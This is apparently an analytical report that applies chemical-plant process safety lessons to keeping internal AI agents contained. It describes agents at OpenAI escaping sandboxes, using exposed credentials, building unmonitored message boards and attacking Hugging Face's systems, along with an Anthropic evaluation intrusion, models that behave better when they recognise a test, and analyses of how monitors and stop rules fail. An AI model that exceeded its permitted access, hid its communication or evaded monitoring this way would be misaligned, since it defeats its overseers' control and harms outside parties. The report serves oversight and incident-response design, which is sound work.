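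After the 2004 release, BP calculated that 4,015 pounds of hexane had escaped and that a flare would have cut the total release to less than 150 pounds. This was good evidence for replacing the system, but BP had collected it for an environmental report and did not review the drum's safety.

BP also had less obvious warnings. In 15 of the tower's previous 19 startups, the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators deliberately kept the level high because losing the flow from the tower could damage a furnace. BP had software to record departures from safe operating limits, but nobody had set a limit for high liquid in this tower or activated the feature that reported departures to managers. Like Equilon after its 1996 release and the Toledo refinery after 2019, BP had learned little from its warnings.

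### Budgets and staffing

Cost influenced several of these decisions. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve the gasoline unit too. A smaller line would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings". Connecting the gasoline unit would have cost more than $150,000, but the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

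BP had also cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25% in 1999 and merged two control-board jobs into one. By 2005, a single operator ran three units, a job BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady conditions. A 2001 review had called for a second operator during any startup. On March 23, the operator managed the startup alone, after 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts.

The CSB counted inadequate resources among the root causes, although the staffing cuts may not have been decisive, since a second operator might have misread the same faulty gauge. Production pressure also made stopping harder. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion heard many accounts of hazards that workers had pointed out to managers but that persisted because "the unit cannot come down now".

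### Investigating a near miss

OSHA's 48-hour deadline for starting an investigation covers near misses as well as actual releases. The EPA's parallel rule, eCFR's *§ 68.81 Incident investigation*, sets the same deadline, and both rules require at least one person on the investigation team who knows the process.

CCPS defines a near miss as an event in which an accident "could have plausibly resulted if circumstances had been slightly different". A vapor cloud that doesn't ignite clearly qualifies. For an internal agent, investigators could ask whether the event would have caused serious harm if the agent had been more capable or had found a password that gave it more access. By this test, an agent's unauthorized use of the internet to fetch a missing file would count as a near miss, even if the file was harmless. A single blocked attempt usually would not, though a hundred in one day might.

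The 48-hour limit for starting an investigation matters because people forget, and staff repair or replace the evidence. It is probably too long for a developer that wants to resume work quickly. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5, and its agents reached the internet again about 52 hours later. An investigation that started at the 48-hour limit would have had about four hours to prevent this. A developer should therefore wait for the investigation's findings before resuming work.

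The limit also starts when the incident happens rather than when it is discovered. Anthropic found its earliest evaluation incident about seven months after it happened. An assessor should record how long the company took to notice an event and how long it then took to start investigating.

The immediate cause of an accident is often a broken part or a person's mistake, so investigators look for root causes by continuing to ask why. In 1995, vapor escaped at Texas City because a valve was open. The valve was open because the operator couldn't easily see its position, and operators were using it because the tower's pressure rose to at least three times its normal level during startup. The vapor formed a cloud because the drum had no flare. Marking the valve addressed only the operator's mistake, while a flare would also have made the other releases much less dangerous.

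### Turning a first warning into a stop

OpenAI had early chances to stop when an internal team saw disallowed activity in late May and when on-call staff investigated an alert on June 27. A rule that required evidence of serious harm might not have stopped the work either time. A simpler rule would stop any run in which an agent has contacted a system or another agent outside its assigned environment. Work would resume only after someone outside the team that owns the run could explain what had happened and confirm the repair.

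In May, this rule would have stopped the affected training more than six weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. On June 27, it would have stopped the evaluation two weeks before those commands. It might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted after an incomplete repair, as it did in July. But someone would have had to explain the agents' communication, which the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about.

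The rule would also cause false stops. Stopping is worth the cost if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the warning would otherwise lead to a serious incident, L is the loss that the stop would prevent, and C is the cost of the stop. Suppose a stop costs $30,000 in idle computing and staff time, and the incident would cost $15 million. Stopping then makes sense if p is more than 0.2%, or one in 500. If the rule stopped 30 runs a month, it would cost $900,000 a month and pay for itself by preventing one such incident about every 17 months.

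Pausing a large training run would cost much more per hour, so the developer would need stronger evidence or a way to pause only the affected agents. But much of the loss from an escape may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, and a developer that counts only its own losses will stop too rarely. Staff can usually pause an AI run and continue from a saved version, whereas shutting down and restarting refinery equipment can itself be dangerous.

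The rule would work only if the right people heard about the warning. In May, they included the staff who ran the package service, the security team, the people training the models, and the teams whose evaluations would later use the same service. An investigation might also have identified outsiders to warn. OpenAI later found that on May 26, agents had used six Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to write to the company's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but an earlier warning could have helped Hugging Face cancel those credentials and look for similar activity.

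### OpenAI's plan for incident response

In its August report, OpenAI said it would centralize its response to incidents involving safety, security and model behavior. It plans to add a procedure for misaligned behavior to its existing response plan, specify which teams must take part, and clarify who makes major decisions. The table compares a workable stop rule with what the company has published.

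| Question | A workable rule | OpenAI's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a run? | On-call staff, without asking | Staff who receive an emergency page may end the experiment |
| When must they stop it? | After confirmed activity outside the assigned environment, or if they can't explain a serious alert within 30 minutes | They are expected to pause if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false; further triggers are in development |
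| What if nobody responds? | Software pauses the run | In development |
| Who can overrule a stop? | A named senior person outside the team, in writing | Not specified |
| Who approves a restart? | Someone who did not need the run's results, after reading the investigation | To be decided |
| Who must hear about it? | Owners of shared systems, affected teams, and outsiders at risk | Teams to be named; notice to affected outsiders "where appropriate" |

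The 30-minute rule is a substantial improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause. Its effect depends on what counts as a false alert. On June 27, the monitoring tool correctly detected agents probing the network, but they were doing so as part of a hacking evaluation. If staff can call an alert false whenever it comes from such a test, they could make the same decision again. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false alert as one in which the agent did not do what the monitor reported.

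OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging but has the same limits as Anthropic's tests of its new monitors on past incidents. OpenAI hasn't published a deadline for starting investigations or a way to track the resulting recommendations to completion. Its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee this work, but the plan doesn't specify whether either must approve a restart.

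OpenAI did stop or delay major work after the July incident. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the research model most responsible for the attack, and of models derived from it. In late August it was still delaying the release of another model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These decisions show that senior leaders could stop work after a public failure, but they don't show whether an on-call engineer could do so after an ambiguous alert.

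### Reporting and retaliation

A stop can also begin with an employee who notices something strange, as the team at OpenAI did in May. Employee participation therefore has to include a way to report problems, a prompt answer, and protection from retaliation. The Texas City refinery had several reporting programs, but workers often did not report serious near misses. Its 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. In the employee survey, injured workers said they felt blamed, and staff complained that investigators settled too quickly on operator error.

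The CSB recommended that BP and the United Steelworkers union jointly run a program for reporting and investigating incidents without fear of retaliation. Sharing control with workers may make such a program more credible than one that only managers run. Safety researchers recommend a "just culture", in which a company protects people who report mistakes and punishes only reckless or similarly serious conduct.

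In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether its staff could speak freely about safety. Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the three had done.

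The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. The researchers also feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

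Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a policy, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed other employees for the same conduct. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can breach a confidentiality rule while trying to make a company safer. To judge the case, an assessor would need to see the policy, the messages and how the company handled similar breaches.

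If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI disagreed with an employee about how to do a job that included talking to outside investigators. A written agreement on what staff may share could reduce such disputes. The dismissals could discourage reporting even if justified, since employees will act on what they believe happened. No public evidence yet shows whether reporting fell. OpenAI could help answer that by publishing the number of internal safety reports before and after the dismissals, along with the results of an anonymous staff survey.

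### What to measure

The number of near misses reported per month can rise because more are happening or because staff are reporting a larger share of them. To tell which, an assessor can compare staff reports with events in automatic logs, as in this invented example.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Times an agent left its assigned environment, according to logs | 30 | 40 |
| Of these, events that staff reported | 6 | 28 |
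| Share reported | 20% | 70% |

Reports have more than quadrupled, but the underlying events have increased by only a third, from 30 to 40. Most of the rise in reports is good news because staff are reporting much more of what happens. The increase in events still needs an explanation. If the company had counted only reports, managers might have concluded that the new reporting program had made things worse.

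The share of corrective actions that staff complete on time shows whether reports lead to changes. By the end of 2004, the Texas City refinery had closed only 33% of its process safety actions from incident investigations. Its overall closure rate for process safety actions had fallen from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The process safety manager linked the fall to BP's 2003 decision to stop counting the measure toward bonuses. Counting it again might help, but could also tempt people to record actions as closed without completing them.

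The assessor should check the most important actions separately. Amoco completed five of the nine actions from its 1994 investigation, but not the two that called for a review of the blowdown system. Even a nearly perfect closure rate does not rule out another fatal accident. By the explosion's 20th anniversary, recipients had satisfied 25 of the CSB's 26 recommendations, according to the occupational health association AIHA (2025), but the fatal fire at BP's Toledo site had happened in the meantime.

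Repeat incidents are strong evidence that an earlier repair was inadequate, provided the company recognizes them as repeats. The eight releases at Texas City all involved the same drum, but their immediate causes included a storm, a power loss and leaking valves, so a database sorted by cause would have made them look unrelated. A developer should also group incidents by the systems they share and by what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's agents built a new message board less than three days after the company rebuilt its package service, and grouping incidents this way would have linked it to the first one.

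An assessor should ask how many stops staff ordered, how many were upheld, and who overruled the rest. Suppose staff order 20 stops in a quarter and managers overrule five, all in runs with an approaching release deadline. That pattern suggests that deadlines can override the rule, even if upholding 75% of stops looks reasonable overall. The assessor should also ask how many stops turned out to be unnecessary. If none did, staff are probably waiting until they are certain before they order one.

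## How safeguards fail together

A developer could do well on every element of an audit and still lose containment because several safeguards stopped working for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a flood at a chemical plant in Texas is a clear example. An auditor who checks the sandbox, then the change files, then the on-call schedule may never ask whether a single event could defeat all of them, because the procedure doesn't require it.

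### The flood at Arkema Crosby

The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, stored organic peroxides, which decompose and catch fire if they get too warm. The plant had redundant refrigeration systems, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen cooling and refrigerated trailers to keep them cold. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded the site, and the water disabled all four safeguards, according to CSB's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxides burned. Twenty-one emergency responders sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents had to stay away from home for a week.

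Arkema understood the chemistry, but the team that analyzed the cold warehouses' hazards did not record flooding as a risk. Employees could not recall more than two feet of water at the site, and Harvey brought at least four. Arkema's insurer had identified the flood risk in a report a year earlier, but apart from a former manager, nobody at the plant seems to have known about it. An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that each of the four layers existed and worked. After the fires, CSB advised plants at risk of flooding to ensure that no common cause can disable their critical safeguards.

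### The arithmetic of shared causes

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together once in 1,000 times.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 8% of the time, and all three do so at once about 0.05% of the time (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08). The total is about 2.05%, or one in 49, which is about 20 times the first estimate.

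The general formula is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that one safeguard fails, n is the number of safeguards, and β, the beta factor, is the share of failures that come from the common cause.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail together | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| Three, with a fifth of failures shared | 2.05% | 49 |
| Four, with a fifth of failures shared | 2.00% | 50 |
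| Three that each fail half as often, with a fifth of failures shared | 1.01% | 99 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.07% | 93 |

A fourth safeguard adds almost no protection here if the common cause disables it too. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause helps nearly as much as making every safeguard twice as reliable.

This model is simple because it assumes that a common cause always disables every safeguard. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for US nuclear regulators, recommends it mainly where data are scarce. The regulators' own models also allow for causes that disable only some of the safeguards. If 15% of a safeguard's failures had a cause that also disabled one of the other two, and 5% had a cause that disabled both, all three would fail together about one time in 140. That is less often than the simple model's one in 49,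 but still about seven times as often as if the safeguards failed independently.

A fifth is high but realistic for some equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested beta factors from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Even at 5%, the three safeguards in the example would fail together about once in 170 times.

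Some of the installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had an excessive share. Part of the difference may come from how people run a plant. For example, a technician with the wrong instructions could miscalibrate three sensors in one afternoon. *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system* (Rahimi and Rausand, 2013) examines these influences.

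These figures don't transfer to AI developers, because they describe groups of similar devices. A sandbox and a human code reviewer have less in common than two valves do. But some shared causes of failure are already known at AI developers. One setting at Anthropic turned off both its biological-weapons classifiers and the logs that might have revealed the gap. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes relied on one package service, and OpenAI has since concluded that its security controls need to be independent of one another.

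Carlucci and colleagues warn that an AI code reviewer or monitor could have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to seven methods for making models behave safely. It compares them with seven conditions under which they might fail, and notes that methods with identical weaknesses would add no protection to one another.

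An assessor can look for common causes of failure by listing what each safeguard depends on, including people, settings, logins, models and suppliers. Anything listed under several safeguards deserves a closer look.

| Shared dependency | What could fail together |
|---|---|
| One login for many agents | Permission limits, tracing of actions, and the ability to stop one agent |
| One model used as agent, code reviewer and monitor | Code review and monitoring |
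| One settings file | Blocking, logging and alerts |
| One small team on call | Alert response, emergency stops and urgent change reviews |

### Gaps in developers' published plans

Some failures have no single cause that would appear in such a table. They happen because one team's warning reaches another too late, or because everyone assumes someone else is responsible. Carlucci and colleagues used three safety engineering methods to look for these failures at their generic developer.

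Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in a plan before anyone examines the working system. It normally starts from a document that describes who controls what, but AI developers don't publish one, so the researchers wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws in force.

They then broke the plan into 21 control relationships. For each one, they recorded who or what acts, the action, its target, and the feedback on the result, and marked each part as explicit, implied or absent. In a second pass, they checked the plan against other evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and judged each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

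The published plans were fairly detailed about monitors, sandboxes and code review, but much less so about who maintains the rules. Four jobs had no named person or team:

- keeping the policy on agents' access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

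California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so it is more surprising that these have no publicly named owner than that the others don't.

Another four safeguards (access controls, lists of preapproved commands, automatic tests of security-related code, and sandboxes) enforced a policy that had no named author. Code reviewers might approve 50 small exceptions to such a policy one by one without anyone considering their combined effect.

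The researchers also found a named executive who could approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit was complete, but no counterpart with authority to reduce a deployment. This is slightly overstated, because they list the same executive as having the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The plans do lack a named person who can withdraw an approval after a model is in use.

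These jobs may still be getting done, since a company may have assigned them without saying so. OpenAI has since partly filled one gap with its August rule that staff who receive an emergency page may end an experiment. An assessor could settle the rest quickly by asking who does each job, then asking that person when they last did it.

### A stop command that comes too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the outcomes a company wants to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. The researchers listed six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and eight hazardous conditions that could lead to them. One condition is that safeguards don't match what the model can do.

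Next they drew a diagram of who controls whom. An oversight team supervises the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. They then asked how each of seven control actions, such as the oversight team stopping an agent, could be unsafe.

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent continues to produce harmful output |
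| What if someone gives it unnecessarily? | The team stops an agent that was working normally |
| What if the timing is wrong? | The command comes after the agent has produced harmful output |
| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The researchers list no case |

Finally, they looked for reasons each unsafe case might occur. They used an AI model to help generate about 250 scenarios, then checked these and grouped them into roughly 30 types. For example, a stop command could come too late because procedures are slow, warnings are delayed, or a flood of routine data hides the warning. The command could also stop the agent but not its code, if automated systems have already passed the code on.

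In several scenarios, safeguards fail even though each person or system does its own job correctly. An engineer might reduce an agent's permissions while an access credential issued earlier still works. Staff might stop an agent but not the processes it started. Two teams might both see a problem and each assume that the other is handling it. Something like this apparently happened between Anthropic and Irregular.

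An unnecessary stop also erodes trust, and people may then hesitate to order or obey the next one. A company that encourages early stops therefore has to explain the unnecessary ones to the people whose work they interrupt.

### Normal variation that adds up

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study how a system could become dangerous even though no part of it has clearly failed. The researchers divided the work at their developer into six functions: engineers use the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers accept the code, monitors examine the agent's activity, and two supporting functions supply computing infrastructure and set policies. They recorded what each function needs and produces, and traced how the output of one affects the others.

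The next exercise was to imagine several functions at the weak end of their acceptable range at the same time. For example, four ordinary events might coincide: an engineer writes a vague request, the agent makes a plausible mistake, the reviewer is busy, and the monitor's result arrives after the code has been accepted. Four patterns emerged from this exercise.

Safeguards weaken together because the same policies shape them and they face the same pressures. Exceptions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code with no extra time. Suppose three safeguards each fail 2% of the time in quiet weeks and 18% of the time in busy ones, and half of all weeks are busy. All three fail together about once in 340 times, because they are all weak in the same weeks. Multiplying their average failure rates of 10% would give only once in 1,000.

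When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's behavior changes immediately, but the monitors remain tuned to the old model. A change review can prevent this mismatch only if it covers the monitors as well as the agent.

When agents write much of a codebase, including its tests and documentation, later agents and reviewers use that work as a guide to what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it can end up in the tests that people rely on to detect it.

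Reviewers usually see an agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself. Even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation rather than what else the code could do. A developer could test this by giving some reviewers the code alone and others the code with the explanation, then comparing how many planted faults each group finds.

The researchers discarded two other candidates. In one, an agent leaked data through the side effects of its work, which seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other was just ordinary software maintenance. The remaining four are somewhat more credible because the researchers reported the two they discarded.

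### Related work and missing data

STPA comes from a broader theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues used both to study a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. For each part of the arrangement, they asked how the AI could make control fail.

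People may be too slow to respond, or may have an outdated idea of what the AI can do. If they underestimate it, their safeguards will be too weak, and if they overestimate it, they may give it work it can't do safely. The AI may use its understanding of its supervisors to hide its behavior. A company may depend on the AI too much to turn it off, or may relax its rules after avoiding problems for a while only by luck.

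Barrett and colleagues expect such weaknesses to build up until some event exposes several at once. They therefore value audits and change reviews for the early warning they give, and consider the absence of either a warning too. This supports the use of process safety elements, but the two papers share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

The incidents that developers disclosed in July 2026 offer a partial test of this work. The late stop command describes OpenAI's response on July 19 well. But Barrett and colleagues excluded systems with several interacting agents, and Carlucci and colleagues' STPA diagram contains only one agent. The hack that METR investigated depended on hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned. Carlucci and colleagues noted developers' concern that models could find unmonitored ways to communicate, but did not trace where this might lead.

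Without data from inside a company, these methods can only show that a failure is possible. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, which requires watching them or examining their records, but public documents describe how they are supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues could not determine whether safeguards drift at any real developer or how strongly explanations influence reviewers, and they declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw the diagram differently and find different hazards. An assessor should treat the findings as a list of things to check and should not score a company on how many seem to apply.

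### Agents that adapt

A more basic objection is that process safety deals with chemicals, which don't look for gaps in their containment as an agent might.

After OpenAI repaired its package service, its agents adapted and got out through a different flaw. A persistent agent with a hard task can find a gap in its containment without wanting to harm anyone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

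Repeated attempts can make an escape likely even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard, 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a fifth of failures share a cause, as in the earlier example, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance. Agents that learn from failed attempts or tell one another what they found would be even more likely to succeed.

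The best reply is that the failures of 2026 also involved ordinary organizational weaknesses. The security advisory firm IANS concluded that OpenAI had significant gaps in monitoring and governance and missed warning signs (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). In Anthropic's evaluations, the internet connection was open from the start. Better change reviews and a rule for stopping work would have helped in these cases whether or not the agents could adapt. This reply is weaker for future agents, which may be better at hiding what they do and leave fewer warning signs.

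Computer security is a better model than process safety for testing barriers, because security teams face opponents who adapt. They hire people to attack their own systems and assume that some attacks will succeed. Anthropic applies this idea to agents by having a model search its own sandbox for weaknesses.

Adaptation also complicates employee participation, which includes letting employees read the hazard analysis and the weak points it identifies. Carlucci and colleagues report that internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of the safeguards that constrain them. A developer therefore needs to share the analysis with employees while keeping it from the agents they work with.

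### Agents that outpace committees

On July 19, OpenAI's agents read an average of one stored secret every 21 seconds until responders began to stop them. At that rate, the agents would have read about 170 more if responders had waited an hour for a committee to meet.

Chemical hazards can also develop faster than a committee can respond. A runaway reaction can destroy a vessel within minutes, so plants set operating limits in advance and use interlocks to enforce them. Aviation also decides before an emergency how pilots should respond. When a collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend, they do so at once, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise.

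Carlucci and colleagues propose a similar rule for agents. Oversight should be faster than any agent action that matters for safety, and if it isn't, the developer should slow the agent down or hold its output until the monitors catch up. For example, if a monitor needs 30 minutes to examine a change, software could keep that change out of production for that long. The delay would be tolerable for most code but harmful for an urgent repair, so the developer would need a procedure for exceptions.

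Speed also explains less of the OpenAI incident than it seems to. Staff had seen the message board weeks before the July 19 alert, so a committee could have met many times.

### Hazards without known physics

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, says it is currently unclear even which hazardous events a safety analysis of frontier AI should include. By contrast, engineers know the physics of a chemical plant well.

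Knowledge of physics protects a plant only if people apply it to the situation they face. At Equilon, nobody did the heat calculation, and at Arkema, the hazard analysis left out the flood. These were organizational failures, and AI developers can fail in the same way. But the Equilon staff could have asked an engineer for the right answer, while staff at an AI developer may have nobody who can tell them what a new model will do.

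A developer has firmer knowledge of an agent's surroundings than of the agent itself. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on models' capabilities and tendencies, and pay less systematic attention to where the models run and what they can access. This seems the wrong balance for internal agents. The paper also describes hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorming session that industrial plants hold early in a project. HAZID could suit AI developers because it can begin with incomplete knowledge, but they would need to repeat it after each new model or unexpected event.

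The table sorts the process safety elements by how well they survive each difference.

| Difference | Elements that still work | Elements that need changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may adapt to safeguards | Incident investigation, management of change, contractor checks | Mechanical integrity: tests need a capable model or a person trying to find gaps. Employee participation: staff need access to hazard analyses that agents cannot read |
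| Agents act faster than committees | Operating procedures, training and pre-startup reviews, which people complete in advance | Emergency response: software has to pause the agent before people meet. Audits: a three-year cycle would span many models |
| Nobody can fully predict a model's behavior | Permits, pre-startup reviews and contractor checks, where they concern the agent's surroundings | Hazard analysis: staff have to revise it after each new model or surprise. Process safety information: test results are only a partial substitute |

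## What assessors have been able to check at AI developers

An assessor needs a developer's own records to find out how old its exceptions are or how quickly its staff stop a run, and access to those records varies. An internal auditor could in principle read everything, while someone who ranks companies from outside sees mostly what the companies choose to publish.

### Internal auditors and company risk reports

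Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board of directors, not to the managers whose work they examine. Most listed companies and banks have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how an AI developer could set up the same arrangement, with audits at three levels:

- Model-level audits test what a model can do and whether filters block its harmful answers.
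- System-level audits test access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response in daily operation.
- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and whether the board hears about problems.

System-level audits come closest to testing whether a developer can contain its agents. Their findings also stay valid longer than those of model-level audits, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. But the board can't learn from them how dangerous the agents are. Governance-level audits are the cheapest, because they rely on interviews and documents, and are probably the easiest to pass. Gomez and colleagues cite the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unrepaired until attackers used them.

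The researchers favor a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive can keep the most sensitive material in-house while the specialists supply technical skill and some independence. Staff who recently helped design a control should not audit it.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, an annual audit would come after about three new models, and OSHA's three-year cycle would span about ten. They suggest repeated audits after a serious incident, as well as rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review might be too slow. If OpenAI had begun a six-week review on May 26, when agents had already reached the internet, it would have ended on July 7, the day the company restarted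 its evaluations. An eight-week review would have ended on July 21, after the attack on Hugging Face.

This is a design for an audit function, not a description of an existing one. At the end of 2025, the researchers found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' company-wide controls. That may change at Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing by late October 2026, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A listing makes an internal audit team likely, but such teams often focus on the accounts unless the board asks for more.

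A company can also publish its own assessment. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. Anthropic bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models probably can't do much harm covertly and that its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm. An appendix describes the company's internal monitoring and its limitations.

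The staff who write such a report have access to more information than any outsider, but they also choose which questions to ask. In February, they did not think to ask about the contractor platforms that lacked biological-weapons safeguards. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review deserves little weight as an independent check because the assessment is about Claude models.

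### Outside reviewers with confidential access

METR's access to developers has varied widely. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) had roughly the same access to the model as a customer, plus a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It believed a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. The evaluation did not cover how Anthropic supervises its agents.

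METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some confidential information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the evaluators' conclusion that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. But the evaluators also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

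The reassuring half of this conclusion holds only if someone at the company begins an active investigation and makes the shutdown a priority. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May and again in June but did neither, so the agents' inability to hide did not help much.

METR has also tested monitoring from inside AI companies. One of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems. At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did similar work from July 21 to August 11. They could read the company's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, as Rein and Kaufman describe. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, which the company has not made public. The assessors found weaknesses in the monitoring at both companies.

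OpenAI later said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR had not evaluated the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A process safety auditor would keep these findings open until someone independent had tested the fixes.

Other reviewers have had substantial access to documents. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. It received an unredacted copy and 110 more pages of material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months, according to a Japanese press account by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

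### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times in 2026. Each time, it agreed with the company's risk rating but criticized part of the argument for it.

| Review | What METR could see | Rating METR agreed with | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other confidential material | Very low but not negligible | Tests of the model's behavior may miss problems |
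| May: automated research | Additional confidential material | Very low | Evidence in the report was inadequate |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Low | Methods might not detect a higher risk |
| November: automated research | Internal version and extensive other confidential data | Low | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

In March, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

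That last point looks weaker now that Anthropic has found the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6. The intrusion happened in an evaluation rather than in public use, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's reasoning. But in March, Anthropic had not yet searched the records that would have revealed it.

The May review concerned the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's report alone.

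The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the most relevant to internal agents. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 15, 2026. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

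The reviewers doubted the monitoring partly because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These described worrying behavior by models and how the monitors had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two kinds of sabotage of safety research were more likely. They also considered Anthropic's benchmark for covert abilities a poor guide to whether a model could evade monitoring. 春夏冬 reports that they recommended testing the monitoring system end to end and publishing four of the redacted passages.

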